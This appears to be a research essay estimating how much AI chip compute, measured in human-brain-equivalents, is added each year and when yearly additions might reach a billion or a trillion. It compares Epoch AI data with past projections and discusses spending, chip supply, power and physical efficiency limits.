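The first three quarters of 2025 are slightly too high, because they predate the cut to Trainium2.

Epoch fitted a trend to its quarterly chip sales data from 2022 onwards and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That rate is too high to use for projections, partly because it includes the surge of 2023, when AI companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. The data also have no AMD, Amazon or Huawei chips before 2024, so part of the jump from 2023 to 2024 is a change in coverage. Epoch considers this effect minimal because those companies made less than 10% of the chips in early 2024, but in the January version of its table they account for 25% of the H100-equivalents in the first quarter of that year.

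Neither problem affects the 2.5-fold yearly growth in additions that Epoch AI finds since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Shipments of Google's chips have kept pace. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, 2.5 times the figure in the sales table for a year earlier.

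The choice between the two rates matters more than any likely error in the count. A thousandfold increase takes 5.8 years at 3.3-fold annual growth and 7.5 years at 2.5-fold. In an older Epoch AI series that covers only Nvidia, the total computing power of the company's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which also suggests that the 3.3-fold rate reflects an unusual period.

### The base-year figure

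Three calculations give the amount of hardware added in 2025:

- **From the stock.** By Epoch AI's estimate, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and total sales reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Two-thirds of that total, or 13.3 million, was therefore new.
- **From the previous year.** Epoch also estimates that additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024. Multiplying 5.3 million by 2.7 gives about 14 million.
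- **From spending.** Epoch AI lists the dollars spent on each chip and its performance per dollar, relative to an H100 at $26,000. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, which at 8-bit speeds works out at 13.7 million.

These calculations all use the same sales data, so their agreement is little evidence that the data are right. An outside estimate is a better check. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI progress, put the world's stock at 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025, and Epoch's rows add up to 9.6 million by the end of March that year.

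Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, implies a smaller addition. It reported a stock of more than 15 million. If the stock grew 3.3-fold in a year, 70% of it was new, so the addition would be about 10.5 million, or 10^22 FLOP/s. But that count left out most of the last quarter's sales.

The base-year figure is therefore 13 million H100-equivalents added in 2025, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. This is the low end of the three results, which is reasonable because some chips sold late in the year were not yet running. The $196 billion in the spending calculation is less than AI Impacts' lowest figure for all hardware spending in 2015, but it bought at least 26 times as much computing power because prices have fallen.

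| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Added in 2025 | Total sold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.3 billion | 2 billion |
| 10^15 | 13 million | 20 million |
| 10^17 | 130,000 | 200,000 |

The computing hardware added each year now exceeds a billion brain-equivalents under the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, but is still below a million under the highest. Under the central estimate, the number of brain-equivalents added in 2025 was about a tenth of the number of human births that year.

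### What the count leaves out

Epoch counts specialised AI chips from five companies: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out phones, ordinary processors, gaming graphics cards and the chips in self-driving cars. AI Impacts' estimate for 2015 roughly indicates how much these could add. If the world had 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s of hardware that year, the top of the range, and the total grew by 25% a year, it would have reached 1.4 × 10^22 by 2025. If each machine lasted three years, about 6 × 10^21 of that would be new in 2025, which would raise the base-year figure by almost half. Every date would then come about five months earlier if additions grow 2.5-fold a year. At the bottom of AI Impacts' range, with no growth, the effect would be negligible.

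Epoch AI also leaves out AI chips from smaller producers, including Microsoft, Meta, Intel and Cerebras. It says that Microsoft and Meta make far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do, and that the five companies it tracks account for the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power.

Epoch does count chips that sit in warehouses or half-built data centres. The figure of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 assumes a three-month delay between a chip's sale and its first use, and a six-month delay would cut the figure to about 12 million. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took only weeks. But chip companies sometimes book a sale before the data-centre owner receives the hardware, which lengthens the delay. With a three-month delay, the chips that went into operation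 in 2025 were those sold from October 2024 to September 2025, or about 11.6 million H100-equivalents according to the table.

Retired chips do not affect the compute added each year, and they barely affect the total stock, because few of the chips sold so far are more than three years old.

### Precision and utilisation

H100-equivalents compare chips by their 8-bit speed, while the base-year figure is in 16-bit FLOP/s. Most chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so a chip with 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 usually has about 2.5 times its 16-bit speed too. Measured in 8-bit operations, the hardware added in 2025 can do 2.6 × 10^22 a second, or 26 million brain-equivalents. Nothing known about the brain shows which format gives the fairer comparison.

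The B300 is an exception to this rule. Epoch's performance-per-dollar figures multiply each chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. On that measure, a B300 equals about 3.8 H100s instead of 2.5, apparently because it is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. Counting B300s this way would raise the 2025 addition from 13.7 million to 15.7 million H100-equivalents.

All these figures are also peak speeds from specification sheets. Real programs run slower because processors wait for data from memory or other chips, and software rarely keeps every part of a chip busy. Epoch warns about this but gives no average, so the 40% in the table is only an illustration.

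| Version of the count | FLOP/s added in 2025 | Brain-equivalents at 10^15 | Shift in dates at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, peak speed | 1.3 × 10^22 | 13 million | none |
| 8-bit, peak speed | 2.6 × 10^22 | 26 million | 9 months earlier |
| 16-bit, 40% of peak | 5.2 × 10^21 | 5.2 million | 1 year later |
| 8-bit, 40% of peak | 1.0 × 10^22 | 10 million | 3 months later |

The two corrections nearly cancel. If additions grew by only 25% a year, the corrections would matter more, and 40% utilisation would delay every date by about four years.

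There is a good argument for applying the utilisation correction. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s uses the average rate at which neurons fire, while the H100's rating is its peak speed. Comparing the two directly overstates the hardware's computing power relative to a brain's, by a factor that depends on the program the chip is running.

That factor may also be changing. The capacity to run AI agents has been growing faster than peak capacity, which suggests that chips doing this work are getting closer to their rated speed. If so, useful computing power is growing faster than sales figures imply.

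## Projections of yearly additions to 2060

Most published projections of the world's computing hardware concern the installed stock. Kurzweil's is the main exception. He estimated how much hardware the world would produce each year and used that estimate to date the singularity to 2045.

### Kurzweil's route to 2045

Kurzweil multiplied yearly spending on computation by price-performance. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument from several pages of the 2005 book:

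1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world spent more than $100 billion a year on computation in 2005, and by 2030 it will spend $1 trillion.
3. In the early 2030s, each year's new hardware will therefore perform 10^26 to 10^29 calculations per second. All living human brains together perform about 10^26.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26, and a year's production will be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today.

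Kurzweil did not call the early 2030s a singularity, because he thought that adding one humanity's worth of computing a year would not yet expand human intelligence enough.

The multiplication is mostly correct. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, and a billion times 10^17 is 10^26, the low end of his range for the early 2030s. The first two steps don't produce the high end. For the mid-2040s, a billion times 10^26 is 10^35, which is a billion times humanity's 10^26, if spending is still $1 trillion a year.

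The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), does not quite match the main text. It puts spending on computation at "already about one trillion dollars" a year, up to ten times the figure in step 2. It also has a formula for price-performance, fitted to the computers of the twentieth century:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11)

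The exponent grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The formula reproduces the appendix's dates, including 2037 as the year when a brain's 10^16 calculations per second costs one cent. For 2045, however, it gives only 2.4 × 10^24 calculations per second for $1,000. At $1 trillion a year, production in 2045 would be 24 million times humanity's capacity, and it would reach a billion times that capacity in 2049. For the early 2030s, the formula gives higher values than the main text. Its value for 2034 is nearly 10^20, which may be the source of the high end of the range in step 3.

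A four-year discrepancy matters much less than what has happened to prices since. For 2025 the formula gives 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000. The AI chips that companies bought that year provided 6.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s for $1,000, about 760 times less. Spending on them was also only a fifth of Kurzweil's trillion. Together, the two shortfalls put the hardware added in 2025 about 4,000 times below what his method gives. (The spending comparison is a little unfair to him, because AI chips are only part of what the world spends on computation.)

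His milestone for the early 2030s is 10^26 FLOP/s a year, or 100 billion brain-equivalents at the central value. If additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would reach it in about 2035, not long after his date. His milestone for the 2040s, 10^35 FLOP/s a year, is a hundred million times the trillion-brain-equivalent threshold. The world would reach it in about 2058 at 2.5-fold annual growth, and not until 2114 at 40% annual growth.

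AI Impacts found no reason why the singularity should begin at a billion times humanity's capacity. If the hardware added each year in the early 2030s matches the capacity of the whole human race, that might already be disruptive, so the later milestone works better as an upper bound. AI Impacts also objected that Kurzweil compared a year's production of hardware with the total stock of human brains, but it called the difference minor, which is correct at his growth rates.

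### Grace's fifty-year projection

Grace instead projected the stock over fifty years from 2016. She started with AI Impacts' range for the world's hardware, 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and combined two growth rates with three estimates of the brain's compute. The table shows results calculated from her inputs. In each cell, the lower number comes from the low end of the hardware range.

| FLOP/s per brain | Brains in 2016 | Brains in 2066 at 25% growth | Brains in 2066 at 86% growth |
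|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | 7 million to 50 million | 470 billion to 3.5 trillion | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 |
| 10^18 | 200 to 1,500 | 14 million to 105 million | 6 × 10^15 to 4.5 × 10^16 |
| 10^25 | less than 0.001 | 1 to 11 | 600 million to 4.5 billion |

The caption of Grace's graph appears to swap two labels, giving "high" world hardware as 2 × 10^20 and "low" as 1.5 × 10^21. This affects the line she thought most plausible, the one with the median brain and high hardware. Anyone who reads the caption literally starts that line 7.5 times too low, which delays every date on it by nine years at 25% growth. With the labels corrected, the line starts at about 1,500 brains and ends near 100 million, far below the world's population. She compared the starting number with the extra staff that a company such as Facebook could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year.

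Growth of 25% a year multiplies the stock by 9.3 over the projection's first ten years, which implies a world total of between 1.9 × 10^21 and 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. AI chips alone provided more than that. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a count of over 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and Epoch AI's later count is 2 × 10^22.

The AI chips' total is only slightly above the projected range, though, and a stricter comparison might bring it inside. An H100's rating assumes lower numerical precision than the ratings behind the 2015 estimate. Halving the total to allow for this gives 10^22, which is within the range. The 86% line was too high, and by a larger margin, since it would have put the stock at 10^23 or higher.

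If both the 2015 range and the 20 million are about right, AI chips alone now exceed the whole 2015 stock, which implies growth of 30% to 58% a year. One likely reason 25% was too low is that it described all computers together. A small category that grows much faster than the rest hardly affects the average growth rate until it becomes a large share of the total, and then the average moves towards that category's rate.

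### Projections that level off

Two more recent projections are for AI chips. AI 2027, which covers only three years, projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 a year, and higher production contributes 1.65. If no chips retire, about 56 million H100-equivalents would be added in 2027. The actual stock is so far slightly ahead of this projection, which implies about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

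*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, by Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives projections to 2050. Shiller started from Nvidia's statement that it had sold 3.5 million Blackwell chips and guessed that these made up about 60% of the world's output. His table starts at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s for 2025, the same as the base-year figure from Epoch AI's much more detailed count.

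Shiller's five scenarios differ in how far price-performance and spending rise before they stop. In the moderate scenario, the FLOP/s a dollar buys double three times in eight years and once more in the next five, a 16-fold gain. Spending on chips grows tenfold by 2032, to about $1 trillion a year. Each chip lasts at least five years, after which a third of those remaining go out of use every year. The stock therefore levels off at seven or eight times the yearly addition once production stops growing.

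| Scenario | Gain in FLOP/s per dollar | Gain in spending | Stock in 2050 (FLOP/s) | Stock in brain-equivalents | Final yearly addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | none | none | 1.0 × 10^23 | 100 million | 13 million |
| Rather conservative | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2 billion | 160 million |
| Moderate | 16-fold | 10-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 33 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Rather optimistic | 64-fold | 25-fold | 4.0 × 10^26 | 400 billion | 21 billion |
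| Highly optimistic | 512-fold | 50-fold | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3.1 trillion | 330 billion |

The gains and the stocks in FLOP/s come from Shiller. The last two columns are calculated at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, with the final addition equal to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s multiplied by both gains. Except in the lowest scenario, his stocks are 1.2 to 2.4 times as large as these additions could sustain, and his description of the scenarios does not explain the discrepancy.

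Yearly additions do not reach a trillion brain-equivalents in any scenario. In the highest scenario, the installed stock reaches a trillion between 2040 and 2045, so the answer to "when will a trillion be added?" depends on whether "added" refers to yearly additions or the installed stock. In the moderate scenario, yearly additions pass a billion by about 2033 but then double only once more.

Shiller gives no single scenario much weight and considers all five lower bounds, because they leave out the possibility that AI speeds up hardware development. Even his highest scenario, which has a stock of 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP/s in 2030, may be too low. If the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 grew 2.5-fold a year, the stock would be nearly twice that by the end of 2030. Part of the gap comes from his starting point, which omits chips sold before 2025.

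### Dates at constant growth rates

The table below applies the dating formula to a rounded figure of 10^22 FLOP/s added in 2025. The growth rates range from Grace's 25% to 150%, the recent pace in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The dates are rounded to the nearest year and are not forecasts.

| FLOP/s per brain | Yearly addition | 25% growth | 40% growth | 150% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Trillion | 2056 | 2046 | 2033 |
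| 10^15 | Billion | 2046 | 2039 | 2030 |
| 10^15 | Trillion | 2077 | 2059 | 2038 |
| 10^17 | Million | 2035 | 2032 | 2028 |
| 10^17 | Billion | 2066 | 2052 | 2035 |
| 10^17 | Trillion | 2097 | 2073 | 2043 |

Yearly additions have already passed the missing thresholds. They exceeded a million human-brain-equivalents in 2023 at the central value, and reached a billion in 2025 at 10^13 FLOP/s per brain. Starting from the full base-year figure of 1.3 × 10^22 would make each date 14 months earlier at 25% growth, nine months earlier at 40% and three months earlier at 150%.

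The date when yearly additions reach a million human-brain-equivalents therefore matters only if the brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s or more. Additions reach a billion a year before 2060 in every case except the high brain estimate with slow growth. They reach a trillion a year between 2033 and 2097, depending on the case.

For yearly additions to reach a billion human-brain-equivalents by 2060, they must grow by 14% a year under the central estimate of the brain's compute. Reaching a trillion requires growth of 39% a year under the same estimate, 22% if the brain estimate is 10^13, and 58% if it is 10^17.

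Growth of 39% a year for 35 years is a 100,000-fold increase. The stock of computing hardware grew faster than that over the previous 39 years, by at least 55% a year on average from Hilbert and López's total for 1986 to the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. This doesn't show that the next 35 years will be similar, because the computer industry was small in 1986 and had much more room to grow relative to the world economy than it has now.

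The 150% column cannot describe the whole period to 2060. At that rate, the world would add 8.5 × 10^20 brain-equivalents in 2060, or about a hundred billion for every person alive. The column is more useful for the next few years, with a slower rate afterwards. If additions keep growing at the present pace of 150% a year for five more years, they will be just short of a billion in 2030. With 25% growth from then on, they reach a trillion in 2061, compared with 2077 if they grow 25% a year throughout. With 40% growth after 2030, they reach a trillion in 2051, which is 8 or 9 years earlier than with 40% growth throughout.

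### Spending and price-performance

The growth rate of yearly additions combines two largely unrelated trends, spending and price-performance, whose growth factors multiply. If spending grows 3% a year and FLOP/s per dollar grows 30%, additions grow by a factor of 1.03 × 1.30 = 1.339, or about 34% a year. At that rate, additions that start at 10^22 FLOP/s become 27,000 times as large after 35 years, reaching about 270 billion brain-equivalents in 2060.

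The world economy grows about 3% a year, so spending growth of 3% keeps AI chips at a roughly constant share of gross world product. The 30% growth rate for price-performance comes from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. In a study of graphics chips, Epoch AI collected earlier estimates that price-performance doubles every 2.3 to 4.4 years, or grows 17% to 35% a year.

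In the latest measurement, which is higher, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. This ratio grew about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%). The table combines several of these rates with 3% growth in spending, again starting from 10^22 FLOP/s and using the central brain estimate.

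| Price-performance growth | Source of the rate | Growth of additions | Billion a year | Trillion a year | Added in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Slowest older estimate | 21% | 2050 | 2087 | 7 billion |
| 30% | Rahman | 34% | 2041 | 2064 | 270 billion |
| 36% | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 40% | 2039 | 2059 | 1.3 trillion |
| 49% | Epoch AI's trend | 53% | 2036 | 2052 | 32 trillion |
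| 66% | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 71% | 2034 | 2046 | 1,400 trillion |

Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval would be enough for additions to reach a trillion human-brain-equivalents a year by 2060. If compute per dollar grew by 49% a year, additions would reach that level even if spending shrank by 7% a year, but if it grew by only 30%, spending would have to grow by about 7% a year.

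The 49% growth rate is a poor basis for projections to 2060 because Epoch AI fitted it to only twelve quarters of very uneven growth. Price-performance rose just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A single jump provides little evidence of how often others will occur.

The measured growth rate also depends on the unit of compute. On Epoch AI's bit-weighted measure, which favours the newest Nvidia chips, a dollar spent on a B300 buys about 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. In 8-bit operations, the unit used to count H100-equivalents, it buys only about 1.5 times as much, so measured growth would be slower for the same purchases.

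A comparison over a longer period supports the higher rate. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 (a version of the B300) costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 chip cost in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as well. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, which is also a gain of about 49% a year over nine years. But this comparison again uses the bit-weighted measure, and it covers only two chips. A rate of 30% is the more cautious choice for a projection over 35 years. The choice between the two rates changes the addition in 2060 more than a hundredfold.

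Higher spending accounted for roughly two-thirds of the growth in yearly additions from 2023 to 2025, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars, a fivefold increase. Price-performance improved about 2.35-fold over the same two years.

A rise in spending brings the dates forward even if it later stops. On the path with 30% better price-performance, spending on chips in 2060 would be about $550 billion. If spending jumped to five times that path in the next few years and then grew at 3%, the 2060 addition would rise from 270 billion human-brain-equivalents to nearly 1.4 trillion, and yearly additions would reach a trillion in 2059 instead of 2064. The jump would raise spending on chips to about $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI says that total capital spending on AI,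 which also covers buildings and power, is already approaching that amount.

### What experts expect after the first digital mind

Some forecasts use the same thresholds of a million, a billion and a trillion but apply them to welfare capacity, the capacity to be better or worse off in a way that matters morally, instead of hardware. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting or related fields in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. They asked respondents how many years after the first digital mind all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans.

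| Number of humans matched | Median answer (years) | Mean answer, without "never" (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 13 |
| 1 million | 2 | 33 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 498 |

Respondents could also answer "never", which Caviola and Saad coded as 10,000 years when they calculated the medians. The means are much higher because a few people expected growth to take centuries or longer.

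The survey's projections count years from the creation of the first digital mind. Respondents had to assume that this happens by 2040 and that the mind is a machine-learning system. If it happened in 2040, the medians would put the billion in 2045 and the trillion in 2050. But the same respondents gave a median probability of only 40% to any digital mind being created by 2040. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably includes too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

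Taken at face value, the medians imply that welfare capacity grows a thousandfold in the five years between the billion and the trillion, or fourfold a year, compared with 2.5-fold yearly growth in AI chip additions. Welfare capacity can grow faster because it doesn't depend only on new hardware. Several respondents expected a lot of computing power to exist already when the first digital mind appears, and its owners could switch chips from other work to running copies. Some also thought that a single digital mind might have a far greater welfare capacity than a human, for example by having many more experiences in the same time.

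Hardware can also grow without adding welfare capacity. A data centre that serves video adds brain-equivalents but probably no minds that can suffer. Even among AI systems, Shiller thinks it most plausible that 0.001% to 0.1% of computing power will run digital minds. His definition requires traits such as stable goals and personality, but not proven experience. In his moderate scenario, that share of the 33 billion brain-equivalents installed in 2050 would support between 325,000 and 33 million human-sized minds. Caviola and Saad's question also excluded minds with much less welfare capacity than a human, however much computing they use.

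One argument in the survey connects the two measures. If a digital mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, running a trillion of them at once takes 10^27 FLOP/s. According to this argument, the world may well have that much "effective compute" by the time the first digital mind appears. If no chips retire, installed hardware alone would reach 10^27 FLOP/s in about 2037 at 150% growth, 2055 at 40% and 2069 at 25%. Effective compute also counts gains from better software, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

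## Limits of money, energy and chip technology

If yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they increase 100,000-fold in less than 13 years. That growth requires enough money, manufacturing capacity and electricity for all the hardware. Limited money and shortages will probably slow it around 2030. The energy efficiency of chips becomes the harder limit later, on the way to a trillion brain-equivalents a year.

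### How long spending can keep rising

The $196 billion that companies spent on AI chips in 2025 was about 0.17% of a gross world product of roughly $115 trillion. For additions to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending must rise 92% a year if price-performance improves 30%, and 68% if it improves 49%. With the world economy growing 3% a year, the time until chip spending reaches a share S of gross world product is

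years = ln(S / 0.17%) / ln(2.5 / (1.03 × p))

where p is the yearly improvement in price-performance, written as a factor such as 1.3. Once the share stops rising, growth in additions falls to 34% a year with the slower improvement and 53% with the faster one.

The table shows the results for three spending ceilings, starting from 10 million brain-equivalents added in 2025 and assuming 2.5-fold growth until spending reaches the ceiling.

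| Ceiling on chip spending | Price-performance growth | Year spending reaches it | Yearly addition then | Year additions reach a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of gross world product | 30% | 2028 | 134 million | 2058 |
| 1% | 49% | 2029 | 280 million | 2048 |
| 5% | 30% | 2030 | 1.4 billion | 2053 |
| 5% | 49% | 2032 | 5.7 billion | 2044 |
| 20% | 30% | 2033 | 11 billion | 2048 |
| 20% | 49% | 2035 | 77 billion | 2041 |

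Adding a billion human-brain-equivalents of compute a year is affordable. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they reach that level in 2030, when chips would cost 2% to 4% of gross world product. If chip spending is capped at 1% of gross world product, the date moves to between 2032 and 2035. Uninterrupted 2.5-fold growth would bring additions to a trillion a year in 2038, but this is out of reach without a transformed economy. Chips that year would cost about 78% of gross world product with the faster improvement in price-performance, and more than four times gross world product with the slower one.

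Past investment booms give some idea of which ceiling is realistic. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026) compares capital spending by the largest cloud companies with earlier peaks in American investment. Telecoms investment reached 1.2% of GDP in 2000, and housing reached 6.6% in 2005. Forecasters expect the cloud companies to spend about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4% in 2025. If they are right, spending will grow no faster than the economy after 2027, and the slower growth in the table will begin before 2030.

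Three per cent of American GDP is a little under 1% of gross world product, so the lowest ceiling is close to what forecasters already expect. Reaching the 5% ceiling would require a worldwide boom almost as large, relative to the economy, as the American housing boom at its peak. The world invests roughly a quarter of what it produces, so spending 20% on chips would take up most of that investment.

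Chips are also only part of the cost. Goldman Sachs and Epoch AI both expect total AI investment to be around $1 trillion in 2026, nearly three times what chips alone would cost if their sales stay on trend. Total investment therefore reaches each ceiling about two years before chip spending does. Financing is also getting harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at five large cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, they must borrow, raise money or draw on savings.

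The best reason to expect higher spending is that customers are paying for the computing. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% during the year, which suggests that demand for chips exceeds supply. But Epoch AI concludes in the same analysis that if computing kept growing fourfold a year, OpenAI's recent pace, capital spending would eventually have to more than double every year from a base of about $1 trillion. That would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

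Demand could also limit growth in compute before money does. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* argues that people's interest in digital minds, more than the supply of compute, will limit how many there are. That argument does not cover all uses of AI chips, but it is a reason not to treat a spending ceiling as a forecast of spending.

Even with flat spending, the installed stock would keep growing for years, because companies would still add more hardware than they retired and each generation of chips would be better. The same increase would take much longer, though. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that the computing used to train AI systems will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. An increase as large as the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. The table implies a similar slowdown in yearly additions, since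 a tenfold increase takes 2.5 years at the recent pace and about eight years at 34% annual growth.

### Shortages this decade

Even buyers with enough money need factories to make the chips. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers join them using advanced packaging, which provides much denser connections than an ordinary circuit board. All three have been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

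The main bottleneck has moved. Epoch AI identifies packaging at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the main one in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that packaging's share of spending on AI chip components fell from 19% in early 2024 to 15% in late 2025, while memory's share rose from 52% to 63%. If more of each dollar goes to memory, a dollar buys fewer FLOP/s and so fewer of the brain-equivalents projected here, which count only arithmetic.

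Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Suppliers of packaging and memory must therefore build new capacity for almost every additional AI chip, while logic factories can still switch to AI chips from chips for phones and other products.

That reserve would not last long. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year, as AI 2027 assumed, additions that grow 2.5-fold a year need about 1.85 times as much manufacturing each year as the year before. AI would then need all the existing advanced logic capacity in 2029 if the world built no more. Few physical industries have grown that fast. Epoch AI cites peak growth of twofold a year for mobile phone adoption and 1.5-fold for solar installations.

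Electricity is also in short supply. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. At the same rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide would need about 22 gigawatts.

The energy efficiency of graphics chips has improved 29% a year, doubling about every 2.7 years. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and that trend continues, the power requirement grows 1.9-fold a year and reaches about 600 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Sharma cites the International Energy Agency, which puts the electricity use of all data centres at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and projects about 945 in 2030. The 2030 projection is an average of 108 gigawatts, less than a fifth of what the 2.5-fold path would need if its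 chips ran all the time.

Sharma's most generous assumption is that AI will account for 60% of data-centre computing in 2030. The agency's projection would then leave about 65 gigawatts for AI, enough for roughly 210 million H100-equivalents. The stock would reach that number by growing about 60% a year from the end of 2025, compared with 150% a year at the recent pace. Utilities could build more than the projection assumes, but for additions to reach a billion in 2030, AI would need far more electricity than the projection would leave for it.

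Worldwide additions of compute can continue after the largest individual sites stop growing, because connecting several gigawatts to one local grid is much harder than finding the same power across several countries. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the power needs of the leading machines double every year. If these trends continue, the largest machine in June 2030 will contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, according to a projection quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

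Several studies find that growth to 2030 is possible. Epoch AI studied four limits on training: power, chip manufacturing, data and delays in moving information between chips. It judged that power was most likely to limit training first, followed by chips, but still thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Its later report, *AI in 2030*, argues that the trends in computing, investment and energy can all continue until then. The report lists chip or energy shortages, regulation and changes in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

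Some companies have announced plans on the necessary scale. The Terafab project, announced by Elon Musk in March 2026, aims to produce more than one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of AI computing capacity a year, enough to run a billion brain-equivalents even at today's efficiency. But construction has not begun, according to Sharma. Stargate, OpenAI's project with several partners, has a smaller target of 10 gigawatts by 2029 and has partly switched from building data centres to leasing them.

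### Power for a trillion brain-equivalents

For longer projections, Sharma uses a simple formula:

FLOP/s = share of power × total power × FLOP per joule

One watt is one joule per second, so multiplying watts by FLOP per joule gives the number of operations per second a power supply can support. Sharma uses an efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule for hardware doing real work, which allows for cooling, moving data and idle time. OpenAI's power disclosure implies about 0.9 × 10^12, although that calculation uses the chips' rated speeds. At Sharma's figure, one brain-equivalent draws 1,000 watts, fifty times as much as a brain.

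| Hardware added | FLOP/s | Power at 10^12 FLOP per joule | Compared with today's primary energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million brain-equivalents | 10^21 | 1 gigawatt | 0.005% |
| A billion | 10^24 | 1 terawatt | 5% |
| A trillion | 10^27 | 1,000 terawatts | 50 times |

Primary energy is all the energy people use, from fuel, sunlight, wind and other sources, before losses in power stations and engines. Worldwide use averages about 20 terawatts. Data centres used 0.24% of that in 2024, and Sharma considers a few per cent plausible by mid-century.

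If the world used all its primary energy for computing at today's efficiency, it could run only 20 billion brain-equivalents at the central value for FLOP/s per brain, or 2 billion at the 10^16 that Sharma uses. Sharma concludes that physical capacity does not limit machine cognition, since today's energy supply could support far more of it than people use. That holds for present use and even for a billion brain-equivalents, but not for a trillion at today's efficiency.

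At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run a trillion brain-equivalents for a year at today's efficiency would cost about $880 trillion, more than seven times gross world product. To run them on one terawatt, hardware would have to become a thousand times as efficient, reaching 10^15 FLOP per joule. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, that would take 27 years, until about 2053.

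### How efficient chips can become

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which limits chips as well as brains. Erasing a bit forces a memory cell that could have held either 0 or 1 into a known state. The information about which value it held cannot vanish, so it leaves the computer as heat. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

One FLOP erases many bits. If a 16-bit operation erased about 500 bits, the limit on efficiency would be 7 × 10^17 FLOP per joule. A trillion brain-equivalents could then run on about 1.4 gigawatts, less power than OpenAI's data centres had in 2025. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory exceed this limit, but today's processors do not work that way.

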